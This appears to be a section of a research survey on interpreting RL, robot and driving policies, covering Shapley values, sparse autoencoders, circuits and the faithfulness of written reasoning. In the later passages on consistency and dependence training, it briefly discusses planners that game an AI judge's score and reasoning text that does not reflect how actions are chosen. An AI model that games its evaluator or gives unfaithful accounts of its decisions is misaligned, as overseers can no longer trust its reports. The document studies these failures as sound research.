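The 100 recorded driving states used earlier to score surrogates show how the three differ. In state (1, 1, 1), a car with no information about its situation brakes with probability 0.04, because the policy braked in 4 of the 100 states. The probability rises to 4/10 if the car is told only that a sensor flags an obstacle, to 4/44 if it is told only that the speed is high, and to 1 if it is told both. The penalty for failing to brake is 10. Suppose also that a car that always acts correctly receives no penalty, so the predicted value is 0 in every state.

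| Subject of the explanation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Predicted value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The predicted value never changes, so no feature contributes to it, even though the car would crash without the features. In this state, the features contribute ten times as much to the return as to the action. On an open road, where a wrong action lowers the return by only 0.1, they would contribute one tenth as much to the return as to the action. Features that influence the action equally can therefore differ a hundredfold in how much they matter to performance.

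Beechey and colleagues find the same pattern in noughts and crosses. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its predicted value is 0 whatever it sees. When the opponent has two marks in a row, those marks contribute nothing to the prediction but a great deal to performance, because the agent needs them to know where to block.

Conversely, a feature can have a nonzero Shapley value but contribute nothing to performance. In a small grid where the best move is always north, moving north is worth 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects 8 whether or not it knows this coordinate.

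Knowing which action a feature favours isn't enough to determine how much the feature contributes to performance either. In one square of another grid, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than the vertical one does, but it also makes the worst move more likely, so the two coordinates contribute equally to performance.

The Amidar test compared the agent's reward, a measure of performance, with the saliency of the score display, a measure of how much the display influenced the network's output. The weak correlation shows that saliency maps are a poor guide to performance, although people use them as one when they explain an agent's success by what it "looks at". It doesn't show that the maps misjudged the display's influence on actions, because the display could influence actions just as strongly in two games and ruin the agent's play in only one.

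The Shapley values depend heavily on the rule for missing features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compare two agents that turn right at a junction where a sign shows a direction and a distance. The first agent follows the direction and chooses at random if it can't see it. The second does the same, except that it turns right if it sees only the distance. The two act identically when both features are visible, but for the first agent, the direction contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right and the distance contributes 0, while for the second, each contributes 0.25.

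The rule can also produce results that describe a hypothetical agent better than the real one. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the destination before picking up the passenger lowers performance. This happens because, under their rule, an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination first. The real agent is never in this situation because it always sees both locations.

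As with the Shapley values in *ReShap*, averaging over states the policy visits gives both sensors equal credit even if the policy ignores one. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the alternative, which fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. A feature the policy never uses then always gets a value of 0, but the calculation includes combinations of readings that normal driving never produces.

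## Sparse features and circuits inside policy networks

Two networks can compute the same score in different ways. Researchers can't detect this from inputs and actions alone, so they also record and change the activity inside a network. Some use sparse autoencoders to break a layer's activity into features such as "the gripper is near the bowl". Others look for circuits, the parts of a network that perform particular tasks. Most of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from language models.

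### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation is *superposition*: a network represents more quantities than a layer has neurons, so it spreads each quantity over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the quantities again. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the standard design:

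1. Run the policy and record the activity of one layer, a list x of d numbers.
2. An *encoder* turns x into a longer list of feature activities, f = max(0, Wx + b), most of which are zero.
3. A *decoder* rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions u_i of the active features: x̂ = c + Σ f_i·u_i.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i.

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. *TopK* autoencoders have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

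The sparsity penalty can favour features that the network doesn't use. Suppose one neuron has activity 2 when there is an obstacle and another has activity 2 at high speed, so an obstacle at high speed gives (2, 2). Two separate features, "obstacle" and "high speed", reconstruct this exactly with a penalty of 4λ. A single feature for "obstacle at high speed", pointing along the diagonal, does the same with a penalty of 2.83λ. An autoencoder with a spare feature will therefore learn the combination, even if the network processes the two signals separately.

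### Scoring an autoencoder

Three scores are common. The first is the average number of active features per input, which measures sparsity. The second is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activity. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always using the average. For the third score, the tester replaces the original activity with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the action or the return changes.

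Variance explained can be misleading about whether an autoencoder preserves a policy's behavior. Suppose a layer's activity varies in two directions. One represents something like the brightness of the road, and has variance 100 but no effect on the action. The other has variance 1 and determines whether the car brakes. An autoencoder that keeps only the first direction explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but loses the information that determines braking. Keeping only the second direction would preserve every action while explaining just 1% of the variance. The first autoencoder has the lower training loss because the loss, like variance explained, measures errors by their size.

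Replacing the activity with its reconstruction reveals this failure. In a policy, the tester should also leave the reconstruction in place for whole episodes, as with surrogates. But this score measures all the features together, so a good score doesn't show that any one feature has the meaning someone gave it.

### Features in robot policies

A *vision-language-action policy* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Ahmed and colleagues trained autoencoders on three such policies, OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, to detect and explain failures. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy had the bowl's position wrong or gave the closing command too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" isn't, their method, MIND, reports that the command came too early.

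MIND names features from a fixed list of concepts. A feature gets a name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature fires, and at least 90% of the time when it fires in new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that the autoencoder had never seen. Individual neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names. This evidence is correlational. A feature can fire reliably near a bowl without affecting what the policy does there.

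The failure detector provides evidence that the named features predict failures. It computes an alarm score from their recent activity, and Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a detector that uses the layer's full activity. The results below are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Policy and tasks | Full activity | Named features |
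|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, two simulated tasks | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.72 |
| π0.5, two tasks on a real robot | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.60 |

The named features are about as informative as the full activity, but they don't make failures much easier to predict. On the real robot, neither detector is clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. MIND's written diagnoses were less successful than the alarms, naming the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

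Ahmed and colleagues also intervened on the features by *clamping* them, or holding a feature at a high value while the simulated robot runs. In OpenVLA, clamping moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while clamping random directions had almost no effect. In π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x moved the arm the wrong way, lowering the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. Ahmed and colleagues do not consider the name wrong, because the feature still identifies a quantity that the policy acts through, but predicting the effect from the name alone would give the wrong direction.

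Clamping shows that a feature can drive an action, but not that the policy normally relies on it. In the original braking network, the hidden unit max(0, x2 − x1) stays at 0 throughout normal driving, so switching it off changes nothing there. Yet holding it at 1 makes the car brake on an open road at high speed. MIND's features do fire in ordinary episodes, so this extreme case doesn't apply to them. Still, switching a feature off when it would normally fire (ablation) would test more directly whether the policy needs it.

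Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied whether a warning of failure can come early enough to be useful. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time. Their autoencoder had 2,048 features, with 64 active at a time. A simple predictor of failure did about equally well with the sparse features (AUROC 0.81) and with the original activity (0.80).

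Rogers and colleagues looked for the *point of no return* in a failed run by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy continue from each one several times. The point of no return is the first tested step after which the estimated chance of success stays at 10% or less. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the sparse features and 0.65 for the original activity, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. A sensitive alarm warned of 88% of the failures in time, but also went off in 64% of the successful runs. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of the failures in time.

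All of this evidence is predictive or correlational, since Rogers and colleagues did not change any features. Success rates also differed greatly between tasks, from 12% for the moka pots to 80% for putting a book in a caddy, so a predictor could beat chance just by recognising the task. One feature looks more general. Of the 30 runs in which it was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. It was highly active when the robot stood almost still near its target, so it may register that the robot is stuck without causing the problem.

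The features an autoencoder finds also seem to depend on how it is trained. Swann and colleagues had earlier found that most features in such policies fire only in a few episodes or scenes, and classed fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the shortage of general features to averaging the activity over a whole frame before training. They instead trained on each image patch, word and part of the action separately, and found many features whose names still fit in new episodes.

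### Features in an agent that learns hidden rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), an agent puts objects of different shapes into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent can't see. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on two such rules. For example, the first rule sends circles to bucket 0 and stars to bucket 1, while the second sends circles to bucket 1 and stars to bucket 3. No move is right under both rules, so one rejection reveals which rule applies. With its weights fixed after training, the agent usually tried one rule and switched to the other after a rejection.

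Tan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the agent's internal activity when it chose an object or a bucket. For each concept, such as "bucket 2", they grouped all the features that matched the concept at least 80% of the time when they fired. They measured the share of relevant decisions that activated at least one feature in the group (*recall*), and how often the concept was true when any feature in the group was active (*group precision*).

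| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets overstates how well the features match the agent's choices. When a bucket feature fires, the agent chooses that bucket only about half the time, because the errors of many features add up. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, a group of features that was always active would also have perfect recall, with a precision of 0.25. The training loss also rewards features that predict the agent's action scores, and the choice of bucket is part of the action, so some of the match comes from training.

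Some individual features are more specific. One fires when the agent starts an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules. This evidence is also correlational, because Tan and colleagues did not change any features. An experimenter could test whether the agent stores the inferred rule in a particular feature by switching that feature off (ablating it) after a rejection and checking whether the agent still changes to the other rule.

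### Circuits and three criteria for them

A list of features describes what a network represents but not how its parts work together, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats circuits as a separate subject. The best-known circuit, in the language model GPT-2, lets the model continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described its parts and proposed three criteria for judging any circuit.

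Let F(C) be the score when only the circuit C works, and F(M) the score of the whole model. The symbol \ means "without".

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) |
| Completeness | F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K) for every set K of parts of the circuit |
| Minimality | For every part v, there is a set K of other parts such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score a lot |

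Suppose a braking network has three units: A copies sensor 1, B copies sensor 2 and S copies the speed. The score is max(A, B) + 0.5·S − 1, and the test sets removed units to 0. In state (1, 1, 1), four possible circuits give these results:

| Circuit | Score alone | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B and S | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
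| A, B and S | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first two are incomplete, because removing A from the circuit of A and S makes its score collapse, while the full network still has B after the same removal. The circuit with all three units is also minimal, because removing A after B lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, even though removing A alone changes nothing.

Researchers can rarely check completeness in full, because even a circuit with 79 parts has about 6 × 10²³ subsets. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes testing random subsets instead. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a test that needs less computation: remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task. For the circuit of A and S, the rest is B,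 which can't make the car brake by itself, so the circuit would pass this test even though it leaves out a working sensor.

Researchers also disagree about whether a faithful circuit should match the model or just perform the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models pick up labels from examples in a prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads (units that move information between words) kept about 60% of the model's margin between labels, far more than a random set of similar size. A larger circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. This circuit performs the task, but it leaves out parts that normally reduce the margin, so it doesn't fully describe how the model produces its score.

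### How the ablation changes the score

To test a circuit, researchers have to put something in place of the activity outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved:

- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to ablate whole parts, single connections or complete paths
- what replaces the original activity
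- which words in the text to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made all six choices the same way. When part of a model's activity is replaced, the replacement can be zero, noise, the average activity over many inputs, or the activity from one other input. Zero and noise can produce activity the model never has in normal use. Average activity and activity from another input stay closer to normal, but they leave in place any information that the inputs share.

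For the GPT-2 circuit, the score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that survives the ablation. Applied to the braking network, this is the percentage of the score of 0.5 that remains. The circuit of A and B leaves out the speed unit, and its result depends entirely on what replaces that unit's activity:

| Replacement for S | Score | Share of 0.5 recovered | Action |
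|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% | no braking |
| Average over the 100 recorded driving states (0.44) | 0.22 | 44% | brake |
| Value from another state at high speed | 0.5 | 100% | brake |

The same circuit recovers anywhere from none to all of the score, depending on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

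When testing policies, testers must also choose whether an ablation lasts for one step or a whole episode. In a long ablation, the car may drive differently and reach states that were not in the data used to compute the average. Its average speed reading might then no longer be 0.44, so the replacement value would become less typical as the episode went on.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

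Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logical operations such as AND and OR.

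They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network. A test that intervenes inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer either.

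When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Policies usually perform many tasks, so they may have fewer valid circuits per task than these networks, but nobody has counted them. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

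Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give correct answers. Also requiring completeness might have excluded many of their 85 circuits, as it excluded two in the braking network. Choosing the smallest circuit is a less convincing way to decide between them. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the explanations to one.

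*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for such ambiguity. Sometimes the data don't settle which explanation is right, and narrowing the range of allowed explanations can help. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior on their own, like the two sensor units. Further interventions are then more useful, because they can reveal the backup mechanism. The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

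### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, while the fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%. An autoencoder biased towards common features could miss a robot policy's feature for a rare emergency.

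On the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, partly random autoencoders scored close to normal ones. The scores, with the partly random version first, were 0.87 against 0.90 for how well short descriptions predicted when features fire, 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising concepts from features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

The mildest baseline comes closest on reconstruction and editing. Its feature directions start out random but can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning, since a direction of length 1 can then have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. With fixed random directions, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The scores therefore reflect learning, but an autoencoder can score respectably with much less of it than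 people assumed.

This check is easy to apply to policies, since it only requires training a second autoencoder with some parts frozen at random values. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar control with their untrained copy of OpenVLA. Rogers and colleagues tested their feature descriptions by using them to predict when the features fire, and got an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. Repeating this test on a partly frozen autoencoder would show how much of that difference depends on learned features.

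In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders on language models, and found that two of the tests did badly. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features tied to one concept, such as a profession, and checks that other concepts can still be recognized. At one common setting, its score varied by 23% when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. *Spurious correlation removal* tries to remove a bias from a classifier by switching off the features linked to it. On artificial data, this test ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When more features were removed, both scores got worse as training went on.

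The most reliable test measured how well a few features can identify a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. But when Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than they varied randomly between training runs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Policy researchers who use these scores should repeat both the training and the test with different seeds. Ahmed and colleagues did so for OpenVLA, and two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

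### False discoveries and certificates

An autoencoder with thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features. They have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but no connection of their own to the label the researcher wants to predict. A classifier gets both sets, and W_j measures how much more weight it gives to real feature j than to its knockoff. The method selects features with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

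(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, so no more than 11 knockoffs can have scored higher than their originals by the same margin. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

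Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The knockoffs also assume a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse features are never negative and often exactly zero. Above all, the test measures association with a label that people assigned. A researcher could apply it to a policy by using the policy's action as the label, but would have to allow for the similarity of successive states, and the result would still be correlational.

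Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, provide a guarantee based on replacing a layer's activity with its reconstruction. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss:

model's loss ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ·η

Here η is the share of inputs that need features not seen in an earlier calibration run, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full formula adds margins for the limited number of test samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from giving every possible next token equal probability. The table shows four layers of Llama-3-8B, whose own loss is 5.29 bits.

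| Layer | Same top prediction after replacement | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) | Limit with unlimited test data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 |

No amount of test data would produce an informative certificate for layers 4 and 16. Layer 20 can get one even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction almost two-thirds of the time, so an informative certificate is a low standard. The results may also understate how well these autoencoders perform, because the experiment used one rule for keeping active features, and some of the autoencoders weren't trained with that rule. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about what individual features mean or cause.

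For a policy, the useful guarantee would bound how much return the reconstruction loses. The tester would have to run whole episodes with the reconstruction in place and count each episode as one sample, because the formula requires independent samples. The stricter version of the certificate became informative after about 5,000 text sequences for layer 30, but took up to 450,000 for layer 20. A simulator can run that many episodes, but a physical robot would need months or years.

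## Explanations written in words

Many recent policies come with explanations in ordinary sentences. Some policies write out their reasoning before they act, so the text can influence the action, and an experimenter can overwrite the text and see what the policy does. In other systems, a separate language model writes an explanation of the policy. The policy never receives this explanation as input, so experimenters can test it only by checking the predictions that follow from it.

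### Reasoning that comes before the action

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves a policy's driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy chooses its action. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether reasoning is functional by removing the written reasoning from driving models. Planning scores barely changed, whereas removing information about navigation and the car's own motion lowered them sharply. The reasoning therefore did little for performance, but this doesn't show whether a given model's trajectory depends on what it writes.

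The planner built by Foutter and colleagues writes three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a *meta-action* such as "yield, keep lane". It then outputs 24 waypoints for the next six seconds. Their definition of faithfulness concerns what happens when someone overwrites a step. If z_k is step k, z′ the new text, o the camera image and a the trajectory, then

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of p(a | z_K) over the later steps that follow from z′

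where z_K is the last step, the meta-action. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn, and the camera image must have no other route by which to restore the original action.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict because it lets the trajectory depend only on the meta-action. The words "turn right" don't specify where the corner is, so a sensible planner also needs information about the road. A more practical test is whether the car makes the new manoeuvre.

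Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training signal, so they use a *consistency score*. It covers five pairs: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the meta-action, the meta-action and the trajectory, and the justification and the trajectory. The score is 1 if the two items in every pair fit together and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with a perfect judge, a policy that meets the definition always scores 1.

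A written explanation can be consistent with an action without having influenced it. Suppose the braking policy wrote "obstacle near and speed high, so brake" in state (1, 1, 1) and then braked. The text and the action would be consistent even if the brake responded only to the sensors. To test whether the text affects braking, an experimenter would have to replace the text with "road clear, no braking" and check whether the policy still brakes.

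A correct explanation can also get a low score. If a planner mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that a pedestrian is ahead and brakes because of those words, the text gives the real reason for braking. It still scores 0, because the scene description doesn't match the image. The proof excludes this case by assuming that each step follows sensibly from the one before, which is not true of a policy that makes mistakes.

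### Overwriting the reasoning of driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the overwriting test on four driving models. For example, they swapped left and right in "nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Any change of wording might disturb a model, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. The first two results columns below give the remaining trajectory shift as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the trajectory ended on the side the model had stated when the text was not edited.

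| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 7% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA usually goes to the side it names, but rewriting its decision moves the trajectory less than deleting the text. The camera image may determine both its words and its trajectory, with little influence of one on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to a rewritten decision, yet it ends on the stated side less than half the time. AutoVLA would do better on a consistency check, but Alpamayo-1.5 does better on the overwriting test.

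The last column may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. A car that nudges around a truck and returns to its lane ends up where it would have been anyway, and on a bend the car moves to one side just by following the road. The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how large a change the new text required. Nudging left instead of right may change the car's path by less than a metre, while driving on instead of stopping changes it by many metres.

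Rewriting the reasoning text also makes it contradict the camera image, much as setting one sensor to 0 creates a conflict that never occurs in normal driving. If the text is changed to "the path is clear" and the car still stops for a visible pedestrian, it is behaving safely. When rewriting the text barely changes the driving, this shows that the text doesn't control the car in such a conflict. The text might matter more when it agrees with the image.

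Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that was given as a reason in the model's output. The object was consistently absent from the new reasoning, but the new trajectory didn't always follow that reasoning.

### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving brings better reasoning. On 200 driving scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version's reasoning was better. But the later version also tended to drive more accurately where the explanations were equally poor, and even where the earlier version's was better. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to reasoning quality. The comparison doesn't test whether either version's trajectory depended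 on its explanation.

They then trained for consistency directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, labelled 40,000 examples. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. A smaller model, Pinocchio, learned to predict these labels, and its predictions became part of the planner's reward. The table compares planners trained with this reward and with others, using American roads for training and German roads for testing.

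| Training reward | Trajectory error (m) | All five pairs consistent | Scene description fits image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% |
| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% |
| Reasoning similar to a reference | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Reasoning makes the trajectory more probable | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Trajectory less probable after swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% |
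| Pinocchio's consistency score and accurate trajectory | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% |

Training on Pinocchio's score gave the highest overall consistency and reduced accuracy only slightly. However, Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from the planner learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. The comparison with human judgments used examples from before this training, when the planner had not yet been rewarded for exploiting Gemini's errors.

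Two of the other rewards encouraged the trajectory to depend on the reasoning. One gave 43.9% consistency and the other 25.0%, compared with 43.4% from rewarding accuracy alone. These results are unsurprising if consistency and dependence are different properties. Foutter and colleagues report no overwriting test of the trained planner, so its higher consistency doesn't show that it became more faithful by their own definition.

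In a test on 66 images with added hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists, the Pinocchio-trained planner recognised the hazard and changed its trajectory accordingly in five images (7.6%), against three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of two images.

### Training for dependence

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) rewarded a model for making decisions that depend on its reasoning, in a simpler setting. An assistant follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of these points. The language model Qwen3-8B can decide directly or reason first. Without reasoning, it spoke in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke in 23% of them. The reasoning clearly affects the decisions, but asking for it produces a different policy,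 so it can't explain the decisions made without it.

Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%. The content of the reasoning has some influence, since keeping the first half preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than neutral text did. But that influence is much smaller than the 27.7% suggests, because disrupting the format alone pushes the model back towards speaking almost every time.

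Mendi and Bent also trained *probes*, simple classifiers, to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. Before the reasoning began, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the conversation. The score was still no higher than 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 at the end. By contrast, when they fine-tuned the model to answer directly, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model produced any text. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be a justification for a decision already made. On complete conversations, though, there was a modest early signal, and a probe at the end may only be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down.

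The reward for dependence was

reward = correct · (1 + 0.3·dep)

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if the full reasoning leads to a different decision from the truncated reasoning. The training did not make the model more dependent on the content. The gap between truncation and neutral text, 12.6 points before training, was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs. With a reward for accuracy alone, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. Results varied more between runs than between rewards, so a single run of each could easily have suggested an effect that wasn't there.

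Mendi and Bent point out that the reward has no neutral-text control, so a model can earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever the words are. The formula also gives no bonus to a model that reaches the right decision early and sticks to it, but gives 30% more to one that first leans the wrong way and then corrects itself, which could encourage staged changes of mind. The training method may also have had little to learn from, because it uses only differences in reward between eight attempts at the same case, and in the original set-up about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts had no such differences.

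### What a score means after training on it

Mendi and Bent see their result as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Consistency can have the same problem. A planner that writes "slow down" while speeding up can become consistent by slowing down or by writing "speed up". Both changes raise the score equally, but the second may not change how the planner chooses its trajectory. A low consistency score is a useful warning before training, but once a planner has been trained on that score, a high one needs support from a different kind of test, such as overwriting the reasoning.

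Training on a score can still help if the score is close to the property people want. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models on *simulation accuracy*, which measures how well an observer can use an explanation to predict a model's answers to other inputs. In one experiment, they added hints to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The observer, a second language model, read the reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the hint. When the reasoning misled the observer, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and was then trained on the new version.

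The observer's score for detecting influential hints without raising false alarms rose by 35 points. But prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points for more varied changes to the questions, and the improvement did not carry over to hints against an answer. The trained model may still follow the professor just as often, since the method rewards it for reporting the influence correctly, not for resisting it. Such a report can be accurate even if its words did not help produce the answer.

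### Testing another model's account of a policy

Simulation accuracy also works for accounts that a policy doesn't write itself. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed two scores for written explanations. They generate new inputs related to the explanation and keep the n inputs for which a reader can infer an answer from it:

precision = number of correct inferences / n

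generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these inputs

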